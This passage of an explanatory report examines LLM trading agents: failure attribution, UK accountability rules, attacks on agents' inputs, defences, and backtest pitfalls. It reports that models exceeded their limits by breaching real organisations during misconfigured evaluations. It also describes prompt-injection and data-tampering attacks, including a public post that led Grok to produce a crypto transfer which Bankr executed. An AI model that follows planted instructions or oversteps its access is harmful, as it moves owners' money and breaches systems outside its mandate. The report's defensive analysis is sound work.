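Their own method first estimates which earlier messages each agent relied on, then checks whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully in the most relevant handoffs. In one run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reached the final answer. Finally, a model reads the whole run together with these findings and picks the decisive step.

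| Set of failed runs | Origin of the errors | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Magentic-One | Inserted | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| DyLAN, a debate-based system | Inserted | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| MetaGPT | Inserted | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five | | 66.8% | 57.6% |

These October 2026 results are among the newest, and none of them comes from trading. When a model was shown the whole run and asked which agent and step were at fault, it averaged 60.3 percent accuracy for the agent and 52.0 percent for the step, so the extra checks improved accuracy modestly. The debate-based system most resembles negotiating agents, and on that system the method blamed the wrong agent about two times in five. On the hand-crafted set, it found the right step in only 18 of 58 runs.

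Two other papers from the same month suggest that the difficulty is general. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was much worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no consistent improvement with model size when models were simply asked for the answer, so waiting for larger models may not solve the problem.

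The low scores may be partly due to how researchers mark the answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several defensible causes, and that benchmarks that accept only one answer make models look worse than they are. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers.

Negotiated trades are likely to raise this problem often. Suppose 4 million euros was the most the fund could prudently buy, and the fund had no cap. If the strategy agent had asked for 4 million, the midpoint would have been 4 million. If the deciding agent had chosen the lower figure, the fund would also have bought 4 million. Either change would have prevented the error, but Guo and colleagues' definition attributes it to the strategy agent because that agent acted first. The manager who approved the midpoint method could have prevented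 this error and others like it, but is not one of the agents in the log.

The benchmarks begin with runs that are known to have failed, but a trading loss does not prove that the trade was a mistake. The firm first has to judge the trade against its mandate and the information available at the time. Automated attribution can then help engineers decide where to look, at an estimated cost of only 1.90 dollars for all 1,228 runs, but it is far too unreliable to settle which person is to blame.

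### Senior managers in the UK

In the UK, regulators can hold individual executives to account under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a regulatory breach in the area that their statement of responsibilities assigns to them. They can also act if the manager breached the regulators' conduct code, which requires reasonable steps to keep the business under effective control and compliant with regulation. The manager's defence depends on what they did beforehand to understand and limit the agent, since a bad trade by the agent does not by itself make them liable on either ground.

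In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave his personal opinion of future trading agents based on deep learning. He took a strict view of how much managers need to understand, saying that "the buck stops with the manager", just as on a human trading desk. Managers often rely on a simplified explanation of a complex model, but the same explanation can fit several models that behave differently. If the model then departs from the explanation, Hall holds the manager responsible for the difference, because the manager chose the complex model over a simpler one.

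By the same reasoning, a manager who uses three negotiating agents where a fixed rule would do should answer for whatever the agents' memo leaves out. Hall's argument rules out a convenient excuse, but it does not establish how much understanding is enough. He considered it less dangerous to use deep learning to find trading signals and then act on them with more predictable algorithms.

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), a January report by the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised regulators' "wait-and-see" approach and asked the FCA for practical guidance on accountability by the end of the year. The report also quoted the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals are "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI, according to the AI company Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026).

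The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice but creates no new rules. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, good practice includes senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, and human oversight that is more than a formality. The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI before deciding how to govern it. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees their AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for them.

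On 24 November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agents in financial services. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. The government's reform of the senior managers regime is unlikely to change that, since *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* says the reform will give firms more flexibility but keep strong accountability standards.

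David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the October examples do little to clarify what regulators expect (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). His complaint has some force for negotiated trades, because a general duty to take reasonable steps does not establish whether the head of trading or the head of risk answers for a compromise between their agents. The FCA plans to work with industry and AI companies on a framework for agentic finance that will cover accountability and delegated authority, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. A firm can already name the deciding agent, or the formula used instead of one, in one executive's statement of responsibilities.

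## Protecting the agent's data, memory and trading tools

A trading agent gets all its information about the market and its own account from its software, so anything that corrupts that information can change its trades. If the price feed is wrong, for example, a strategy agent, a risk agent and a deciding agent can all reason correctly and still agree on a bad order.

### How false inputs lead to wrong trades

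False news can mislead an agent that is following its instructions. An agent told to trade on news will tend to sell a company's shares after a report of fraud, whether or not the report is true. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, fed fabricated market information on 15 US shares to a simple trading agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The fabrications changed the agent's decision in 62 percent of trials, compared with only 14 percent for text containing new instructions for the agent. With no added text, the decision stayed the same in all 150 repetitions.

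Newer models also react to false news. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the review of 15 research systems, also by Wang and Saxena, includes a test of three 2026 models. Each model managed 300 shares in a company and read an unsourced report that regulators were investigating it. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna sold in 77 percent of cases, and the DeepSeek and Gemini models sold every time, nearly always the whole holding.

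A model may appear to detect a hoax when it has only memorized that particular one. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Given that message, the Gemini model sold in 28 percent of cases, and most of its other replies identified the hoax. When the researchers replaced Obama's name with "the President", the model sold in 96 percent of cases.

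An altered tool output can cause even a simple rebalancer that ignores news to make unnecessary trades. Suppose the fund is at its target weights, with 63.6 million euros in equities and 42.4 million in bonds, and a faulty price tool reports equities 10 percent too high. The agent calculates that the portfolio is worth 112.4 million euros, with 70 million in equities, and sells about 2.5 million of equities although no trade is needed.

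A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the documents it reads as text, so it may follow an instruction that an attacker has planted in a company report. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The possible damage depends on the agent's tools, and ranges from a wrong score, if the agent only scores news, to a trade, if it can place orders. Injected instructions had a low success rate in Wang and Saxena's test, but this is only partly reassuring because their agent had no tools. On LivePI, a benchmark of general-purpose agents that the review cites, injection succeeded in 10.7 to 29.6 percent of cases against GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

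### A position bought twice

A corrupted record of positions can do more lasting damage, because the error returns at every decision. Take the client with 20,000 dollars in the part of the account open to the AI, and suppose the agent's task is to keep 10 percent of that in one company. On Monday it buys 2,000 dollars' worth. The trade completes, but a fault stops the agent's position file from updating. On Tuesday, the agent reads a holding of zero and applies the usual formula:

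order = 10% × 20,000 − 0 = 2,000 dollars

The correct order is zero. The second purchase doubles the concentration, and the error continues each morning until someone notices:

| Morning | Holding in the agent's file | Order | True holding | Share of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | Buy 2,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Tuesday | 0 | Buy 2,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| Wednesday | 0 | Buy 2,000 | 6,000 | 30% |

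If the share price falls by 30 percent after Tuesday's purchase, the client loses 1,200 dollars instead of 600. After ten trading days at a steady price, the whole 20,000 dollars is in one company.

The agent's written reasoning looks sensible each time, and a risk agent that reads the same file will probably approve the orders. A limit of 2,500 dollars per order would not block any of the purchases. A 15 percent exposure limit would stop Tuesday's order as a last defence, but only if it is calculated from the broker's figure for the holding rather than the agent's.

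### What TradeTrap disturbed and what happened

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) caused this failure deliberately in a backtest. They replayed prices from 1 to 31 October for about 100 shares in the Nasdaq-100 index. Each agent started with 5,000 dollars and no holdings, and paid no fees or slippage.

The study compared two kinds of agent. An Adaptive agent chooses which tools to call and when, while a Procedural agent always goes through the same stages of analysis, decision and execution. The researchers disturbed one component at a time: the market information, the prompts that shape the strategy, or the records of trades and positions. They name trade execution as a fourth component but did not disturb it in their main experiments.

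In the state-tampering test, software altered the positions that the agent read, while a separate log kept the true ones. The Adaptive agent always saw that it held none of one stock, so it kept buying. The Procedural agent always saw a positive holding, so it kept selling. Because the test allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares), the Procedural agent built up a position that lost money as prices rose. In this table, concentration is the largest single holding as a fraction of the portfolio.

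| Agent and condition | Total return | Average concentration | Maximum concentration | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive (Clean) | 7.81% | 26.07% | 39.17% | 2.33% |
| Adaptive (Tampered) | 9.83% | 43.96% | 63.09% | 3.12% |
| Procedural (Clean) | 0.91% | 12.72% | 19.24% | 1.59% |
| Procedural (Tampered) | −61.02% | 97.59% | 100.00% | 91.97% |

The Adaptive agent earned more with a false record than with a true one, because the share it kept buying went up. Portfolio concentration was a better warning sign than return, since an owner who watched only the return would have thought the agent was improving.

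The two agents received opposite errors, so the Procedural agent's collapse does not show that fixed stages are more dangerous. That agent's positions averaged more than six times its capital, which an exposure limit or a broker's borrowing rules should have prevented.

The other disturbances did less damage. Each cell below gives the undisturbed result first.

| Disturbance | Agent | Total return | Maximum concentration | Maximum drawdown |
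|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered prompts | Adaptive | 7.81% → 0.89% | 39.17% → 99.98% | 2.33% → 8.12% |
| Altered prompts | Procedural | 0.91% → 0.57% | 19.24% → 16.40% | 1.59% → 1.83% |
| False trade history | Adaptive | 7.81% → 1.88% | 39.17% → 42.72% | 2.33% → 3.41% |
| False trade history | Procedural | 0.99% → −0.17% | 16.13% → 15.32% | 1.53% → 1.74% |
| False news | Adaptive | 11.59% → 5.26% | 79.66% → 77.13% | 4.67% → 4.92% |

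False news hardly changed the Adaptive agent's concentration because genuine news had already raised its peak from 39 to 80 percent. Yan and colleagues say that the Procedural agent's 5.83 percent return under false news stayed close to its clean baseline. The claim lacks support because their table has no clean run to compare that return with, and the same kind of agent earned only about 1 percent in the other clean runs.

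In another test, a hijacked tool falsely reported that Microsoft and Apple shares had fallen by about 60 percent. The Adaptive agent spent 78 percent of its cash on them and sold everything the next day, when the reported prices recovered. A day later it decided to do nothing because it mistakenly believed it still held nine Apple shares, even though nobody had tampered with its position records in this test.

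These results cover one month of a rising market, and the tables give a single figure for each condition. The Procedural agent's clean return differs slightly between tests, so a drop from 0.91 to 0.57 percent could be chance. The 61 percent loss and the jump to almost 100 percent concentration are too large to dismiss as chance.

### Security ratings of fifteen published designs

TradeTrap shows what can happen when an agent relies on a false record. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examines how many of 15 published designs guard against such failures. Two experts rated each design on nine criteria, four for coping with market stress and five for security.

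| Criterion | No credit | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of a crash | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Fast reaction without waiting for a language model | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Containing losses | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Recovery after a crash | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| False market information | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Injected instructions | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Misuse of tools | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Corrupted memory | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Harm from an agent already compromised | 6 | 7 | 2 |

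All nine full ratings went to designs that lack the component at risk, such as a system with no long-term memory to corrupt. The review found no design that validated its information end to end, isolated its parts from one another, or could contain a compromise. A language model that applied the same criteria disagreed with the experts 53 percent of the time, so the finer ratings depend on judgement.

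The researchers also audited the seven systems that had released their code, using an AI model for much of the work. None enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model. Four stored memory without checking what went into it, and two ran model-generated code directly on the operator's computer. QuantAgent's released code lacked the risk agent that its paper describes.

Both studies examine research systems, and none of the seven releases can send an order to a broker. A "no credit" rating means only that the paper describes no such control; a running system may have one. By law, a regulated firm that adopted one of these designs would have to add pre-trade controls, so the ratings are not evidence that banks and funds trade without them.

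The studies matter more directly to people who copy the code. TradingAgents has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub. Private investors who connect it to a brokerage account have to add the missing protections themselves. Firms should still take the failures reported in TradeTrap seriously, because pre-trade controls cap an order's size but don't check whether the news behind it is true or the position file is correct.

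### A live theft through two connected AI systems

The Lobstar Wilde transfer was an agent's own mistake, but in May 2026 an outsider took about 200,000 dollars in cryptocurrency from a wallet tied to Grok, xAI's assistant on X, according to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, which relays a CryptoSlate report. The attacker used a public post to make Grok produce a transfer request. Bankr, an AI agent that trades and transfers cryptocurrency on plain-language instructions, then carried it out.

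Bankr had created the wallet automatically, as it does for any X account that interacts with it. A membership token in it gave the wallet wider transfer rights. An earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers had not carried that protection over to the latest version. Bankr's developer said 80 percent of the money had come back.

On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 user wallets. It halted all transactions and promised to reimburse the losses, which The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) puts at $170,000 or more. The cause is unclear. In Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), the founder of a security firm attributes the thefts to someone manipulating the AI agent, while one victim suspected stolen keys and Bankr said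 malware was possible. The Grok theft is therefore the better example of a loss through a compromised agent, although the account of it relies largely on the developer's statements.

### Checking positions and confirming news

The most direct defence against a false position record is to compare it with the broker's. Before each order, code outside the model fetches the account's holdings, open orders and cash from the broker, and blocks the order if the agent's figures differ. In the doubled purchase, the broker's record shows 2,000 dollars of shares on Tuesday and the agent's file shows none, so the code blocks the second purchase. The code needs its own connection to the broker. Yan and colleagues corrupted the tool through which the agent read its positions, so querying that tool again would have repeated the error.

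The extra request adds a negligible delay to daily rebalancing. An agent that updates its quotes many times a second may have to check at intervals instead, and errors can get through between checks. False alarms also occur when an order completes between the two readings, but a second comparison a few seconds later should clear most of them. TradeTrap demonstrates the harm but does not test this remedy. The case for it is still strong, because simple subtraction would have exposed the mismatch.

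To guard against false news, the agent should confirm a report with a separate source before trading. It will then miss the first minutes after a genuine report, and the whole opportunity if no second outlet publishes the news. This would not affect the 60/40 fund, which does not trade on news.

The evidence for requiring confirmation from a second source comes from a simulated market in the 15-system review. A fake headline led 400 agents to sell, and the price fell by almost 10 percent on average. A confirmation rule eliminated the agents' effect on the price, but the researchers had arranged that no second source carried the headline. When the check failed for half of the agents, as it might if one outlet copied another, the price still fell by at least 5 percent in 88 percent of runs.

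Adding agents is a poor substitute for adding sources. Wang and Saxena gave the same false information to teams of agents that all read one news feed. A single agent changed its decision in 75 percent of trials. When three analyst agents debated before the trade, the rate was 74 percent, because the discussion produced an apparent consensus around the false story. When the analysts worked separately and another agent combined their assessments, the rate fell to 9 percent. However, the extra model calls take time, and TradingAgents already takes more than four minutes to make a decision.

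A simpler measure is to cap any trade based on a single unconfirmed report. With a cap of 500 dollars, a false story could lead the agent to trade only 2.5 percent of the client's 20,000 dollars. The cap would also reduce the agent's profits from early reports that turn out to be true. Wang and Saxena expect firms to adopt such caps early because they are simple, but have not measured their effect.

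### Tracing data and separating reading from ordering

Every item the agent reads can carry a label recording its source, its time and whether anyone verified the sender. The agent can then give a company's official filing more weight than an anonymous post. After an incident involving a false item, staff can use the labels to find the trades and stored memories that relied on it.

False content can come from a genuine source. In 2000, a genuine news wire distributed a fake press release about the US company Emulex, which cut the company's market value by 2.2 billion dollars in 16 minutes. All three models in the review's test sold their whole holding every time they read a version of it. The review concludes that checking the source label would probably not have caught this hoax or the three others it replayed.

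A stricter rule would let the agent act only on announcements signed by the company concerned. The agent would then miss every genuine story that appears elsewhere first. Wang and Saxena also say the necessary infrastructure does not exist yet. For memory, the review recommends, but does not test, holding doubtful entries in a separate store until something confirms them. This slows the agent's learning from recent events.

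An agent is less exposed to hostile text if one component reads news and documents and another places orders. The reading component has no tool for placing orders. It gives the second component only a fixed form of output, such as a score between −1 and 1, and the second component never sees the original text. An instruction to sell everything cannot pass through a field that accepts only a number, though a false story can still distort the score. The currency dealer in FMSB's example similarly keeps its language models away from the market.

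The Grok theft shows the danger of leaving out this separation, since one system treated another's reply to a public post as an order. It is a single incident, though, and did not test the defence. The separation adds a step and loses some detail, because a single score cannot show that a merger still needs a regulator's approval. The review also suggests requiring two independent signals for large or urgent orders, which would delay the trades where speed may matter most.

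### Limiting credentials and withdrawals

A credential is the password, key or token that gives software access to an account. A narrow credential might allow the agent to read positions and trade two named funds in one account, from one known computer, until 17:00 that day. A thief who copied it at 15:00 could use it for only two hours, and only from that computer.

The code audit found two research systems that could expose their keys. One could include an access token in an error message that the language model then read, and the other printed its market-data key on the screen. Criminals also ask for credentials directly. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a supposed trading agent that installs malware. The malware replaces the crypto wallets in the user's browser with copies that send the passwords to attackers. Expiry dates offer little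 protection against this attack, because a wallet's password normally doesn't expire and gives access to everything in the wallet.

After the Grok theft, Bankr advised operators to restrict keys to specific permissions and approved internet addresses. None of these studies tests experimentally how much such restrictions reduce losses, so the argument for them relies on incidents and on the fact that a key can't be used for anything the broker's system refuses. The drawback is that if a credential expires and the renewal fails, the agent stops, possibly overnight, and misses purchases as well as sales meant to limit a loss. Stop-loss orders already placed with the broker would normally remain in force.

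The agent's credential should also not permit withdrawals, as in the example mandate. Without transfer rights, Bankr's agent could not have sent the tokens to the attacker's wallet, whatever Grok wrote. An agent with one brokerage account misses no trades because of this restriction, but one that works across several exchanges may miss some while it waits for its owner to move money between them.

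Even if an account allows no withdrawals, an attacker can extract money from it by getting the agent to overpay for something the attacker is selling. This is much easier with an obscure token than with a large exchange-traded fund, so the mandate's list of permitted instruments also protects against theft.

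## Testing the agent before it trades with real money

Limits and narrow credentials cap how much a bad agent can lose, but the owner also needs evidence that the agent places the right orders. Testing usually moves through five stages, each closer to real trading.

### From backtest to wider release

Testing starts with a backtest, then moves to a simulated market where prices respond to the agent's orders and testers can stage a crash, a trading halt or a broken price feed. Paper trading follows, using live prices and simulated money. The agent then trades a small amount of real money, and a wider release raises that amount in steps.

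Suppose the fund, with its 106 million euros, wants an agent that chooses the target weights as well as placing the orders. It might set these conditions:

| Stage | What it can reveal | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Wrong calculations; strategies that fail even on familiar data | Correct orders in every fixed test case; result after costs at least as good as a plain 60/40 rule |
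| Simulated market | Behaviour in a crash, a halt or a data failure | No order outside the mandate in 300 runs of each scenario |
| Paper trading | Late data, missed decisions, wrong position records | Three months in which staff can account for every order |
| Small live allocation of 1 million euros | Real trading costs, partly completed orders, settlement | Three months with costs below 0.07 percent of the amount traded and no unexplained difference from the broker's records |
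| Wider release to 5, 25 and then 106 million | The effect of larger orders on prices | Costs still below 0.07 percent at each step; otherwise the allocation goes back down |

None of the live conditions concerns profit, because a few months of trading results are weak evidence of skill. A plain 60/40 rebalancer makes no forecasts, and staff can check each of its orders with arithmetic, so it could pass through the stages in weeks.

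The test environment must not contain any password or key that works on a live account, because an agent in a misconfigured test can reach real systems. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

### When the model has read about the test period

A conventional backtest supplies only the data available on each date. A language model's trading decisions may still reflect later information, because its training text can include articles about what prices did after that date. Researchers call this look-ahead bias.

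*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared how five published agents, including TradingAgents and FinMem, performed before and after the end of their model's training data. All five ran on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They traded Nasdaq-100 shares over six months of 2021, which the training data could have covered, and over the last six months of 2024. The market rose 13 to 14 percent in both periods, but the agents' total returns were 50 to 72 percent lower in the second. Their Sharpe ratios, which measure return against risk, fell by 51 to 62 percent.

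Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on cash) ÷ standard deviation of returns

The team also asked GPT-4o and two other models 2,000 questions about market history, such as Nvidia's closing price on 15 March 2022. Average scores ranged from 85 percent for prices to 93 percent for the effects of events. In another test, the researchers altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing earnings reports or replacing real prices with random ones. Between 69 and 82 percent of the predictions stayed the same, which suggests that the agents relied more on memory than on the data they were given.

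The paper's claim that returns collapse to "a statistical zero" is overstated, since the agents kept 28 to 50 percent of their earlier returns. Comparing two half-years also can't separate look-ahead bias from other differences between 2021 and 2024.

*DatedGPT* (2026) isolates the bias better by comparing models trained with and without later text. Later text raised the Sharpe ratio in three models (from 3.20 to 3.65, from 3.37 to 3.52 and from 0.86 to 1.46) but not in a fourth. Most of these gains are much smaller than the drop in *Profit Mirage*. Model size may be part of the reason. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes earlier work by Benhenda in which DeepSeek's returns fell by about 22 percentage points after its training cutoff. Benhenda also found that ordinary models got worse as they grew, and attributed this to memorised facts having more influence.

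Starting the backtest after the supplier's stated cutoff may not be enough. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 financial facts from each month and looked for the month when accuracy settled at a low level.

| Model | Supplier's stated cutoff | Accuracy reaches its low level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
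| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

A backtest of Sol starting in March 2026 would include three months that the model's training data partly covers. The training data may also include individual facts from after June.

How much this knowledge helps depends on the task. Li, Wan and colleagues had four models rank 30 US shares and funds by expected return, and compared them with an older model over the same months. After the four models' knowledge cutoffs, the correlation between their rankings and actual returns fell by 0.33 more than the older model's. In China, the difference was only 0.05 and could be due to chance. For three of the four models, the ranking test covered only three months after the cutoff. Sol's recall of companies' earnings per share fell from 87 to 31 percent, but its earnings forecasts did not worsen significantly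 more than the older model's.

An owner could hide company names from the model instead. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) warns that this removes some cues but leaves subtler ones. For example, Kodak's shares traded up roughly 318 percent the day after it announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and a model could recognise Kodak from the loan alone. Removing the figures as well may take away information a genuine forecast needs, and *MemGuard-Alpha* cites evidence that this loss can be worse than the bias. Training a separate model for each year avoids both problems, but it is expensive, and a fund that rents its model cannot do it.

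Owners can estimate how much of an agent's result comes from memory. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) builds a currency portfolio entirely from what the model remembers of past returns and uses it as a benchmark. If an agent's profits disappear after controlling for that portfolio's returns, the agent was probably recalling rather than forecasting. The study also compares GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 over the months after GPT-3.5's training ended. A performance gap that appears only in those months would suggest that GPT-4o was relying on memory.

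### Costs, failed companies and longer tests

Many published backtests would be unconvincing even without look-ahead bias. The original test of FinMem, for example, covered five shares over six months. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, retested FinMem and another agent, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. They charged commissions and included companies that had since left the stock market.

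Leaving those companies out creates survivorship bias. Suppose an index contained 100 companies, of which 95 gained 10 percent and five went bankrupt. An equal investment in each would have earned:

(95 × 10% − 5 × 100%) ÷ 100 = 4.5%

A backtest that used only the survivors would report 10 percent. The real effect is usually smaller. Li, Kim and colleagues cite studies that put it at 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year. Testing on a few famous shares, such as Tesla and Amazon, has a similar effect, because they became famous partly by rising in price. Xia and colleagues examined 80 trading systems. Controls for survivorship were reported for 48 of them, and chronological data splits for 50.

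Commissions depend on account size and how often the agent trades. The long test used a broker's standard fee of 0.49 cents a share, with a minimum of 99 cents an order. That minimum is about 0.5 percent of a 200 dollar order, ten times the rate assumed for the fund. A retail customer whose backtest used the fund's rate would badly underestimate the cost. Relative to its trading, FinMem spent five to nine times as much on commissions as FinAgent, and its extra activity was not profitable.

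The table gives the average annual return from two ways of choosing shares, with the Sharpe ratio in brackets.

| Shares tested | Buy and hold | FinAgent | FinMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen at random | 6.7% (0.32) | 4.5% (0.09) | −0.1% (−0.25) |
| Shares with strong past returns | 9.9% (0.38) | 14.0% (0.10) | 3.6% (0.03) |

FinAgent earned more than buy-and-hold on shares that had been rising, but with a lower Sharpe ratio. Neither FinAgent nor FinMem produced statistically significant alpha, the part of a return that market movements do not explain. In years when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20 percent, buy-and-hold had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. The agents were too cautious in those years and took too much risk in years when the index fell by at least 20 percent.

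The models were probably trained on text about much of this period, which should have helped them, so their poor results are more informative than good ones would have been. Long backtests are therefore useful despite look-ahead bias. If an agent fails even on familiar data, there is little reason to trust it with real money, though success would prove little. However, the retest covered only two agents, and suppliers have since released better models than the ones those agents used, so it doesn't establish that current agents lack skill.

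### How much a track record proves

Even a clean record has to be long before it can distinguish skill from luck. Suppose a strategy earns 10 percent a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 10 percent, so its Sharpe ratio is 1. The standard error of its average return is 10 percent divided by the square root of the number of years. The t-value, which is the average divided by its standard error, is therefore:

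t = 10 ÷ (10 ÷ √years) = Sharpe ratio × √years

Statisticians commonly ask for a t-value of about 2. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years to reach it, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16. These figures are approximate and assume that returns in different years are independent and that the strategy does not change.

These requirements conflict with the need to avoid look-ahead bias. For GPT-6 Astra, the clean test period starts in about July 2026. By the end of November, it was five months long, and a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would have a t-value of only 0.65. A t-value of 2 would require a Sharpe ratio of 3.1.

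Trying many strategies and keeping the best makes luck look even more like skill. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but the ratio measured over one year varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. One such strategy has roughly a 2.3 percent chance of exceeding 2. If the owner tests 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

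On average, the best of the 100 will have a ratio of about 2.5.

Language models make it easy to run 100 trials without noticing. Five versions of the instructions, four models and five risk settings give 100 combinations. Because these variants resemble one another, the best result will usually look less impressive than the best of 100 independent strategies, but it will still tend to overstate how good the chosen variant is.

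The owner should record every version tried, including the abandoned ones, and keep one period of data untouched for a single final test. A strict adjustment for 100 trials divides the usual 5 percent error rate by 100, which raises the required t-value to about 3.3. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would then need 11 years of returns to reach that value. The deflated Sharpe ratio, cited in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), adjusts the measured ratio for choosing the best of many trials and for returns that are not normally distributed.

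### Alpha Arena and other live comparisons

Live trading avoids look-ahead bias because future prices cannot be in a model's training data. In autumn 2025, the AI laboratory Nof1 ran a live trading contest called Alpha Arena. According to its technical post, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 gave six models 10,000 dollars each to trade autonomously in real markets. Each received the same instructions and only numerical data. The models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies and, according to *Zero alpha*, an independent analysis, made decisions every three minutes.

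The first season ended on 3 November. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances that Nof1's founder announced:

| Model | Final balance in dollars | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | 12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | 10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | 4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | 4,126 | −59% |

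Together, the six accounts lost 30 percent of their money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that OpenAI's model lost 63 percent, slightly more than the founder's figure implies. It also reports that Grok, Gemini and OpenAI's model bet on falling prices more often than the others, and that Claude rarely did.

Nof1 found that the models differed in how much risk they took, how large their positions were and how long they held them, and that small changes to the prompt affected their behaviour. Different wording might therefore have changed the ranking.

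AI World's *AI Agents against the Market* (2025) reports Nof1's argument that markets are the ultimate test of intelligence because they require foresight, adaptation and disciplined risk management. They may require all three, but a contest of just over two weeks can hardly measure them, because a model would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 10 to reach a t-value of 2 in a fortnight. The large losses in the contest are more useful evidence. They show that the models, with the instructions they were given, would take enough risk to lose more than half of an account within weeks.

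The next contest, Season 1.5, repeated the experiment with shares. The podcast Limitless reports that eight models competed with 320,000 dollars at stake, which works out to 10,000 dollars per model in each of four competitions. Grok 4.20 won after two weeks, gaining 12 percent on average and making money in all four competitions, according to the founder's statement in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025). GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 came next, so the first season's winner did not make the top three.

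Four profits out of four sounds convincing, but suppose that none of the models had any skill and that each competition was equally likely to end in a profit or a loss. One model would make money in all four competitions one time in 16. The chance that at least one of eight independent models did so is:

1 − (15 ÷ 16)⁸ ≈ 40%

The four competitions also took place in the same market over the same two weeks, so a model that did well in one was more likely to do well in the others.

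Later comparisons have not settled the matter. LiveMACE ran for only a month and had one account for each model and set-up. Hua and colleagues reviewed the benchmarks available by August 2026 and concluded that neither a strong model nor good forecasts reliably lead to good trading under live conditions.

### Repeated runs for an agent that varies its answers

One correct result settles a test case for a fixed-rule algorithm, but not for a language-model agent, whose answers vary. If the agent makes an error in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing none in n runs is:

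chance of no errors = (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent with a 1 percent error rate would complete 100 test runs without an error 37 percent of the time, but 300 runs only 5 percent of the time. The owner can take 300 clean runs as reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. Even a rate just under 1 percent may be too high, because an agent that makes one decision on each of 250 trading days could make two or three bad ones a year. Getting the same assurance that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean runs.

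Testers should compare the agent's orders across runs rather than its explanations. If the agent cites drift in one run and risk in another, but sells 2.4 million euros of equities in both, the result is the same. Testers should also change details that should not matter, such as the sequence of the holdings.

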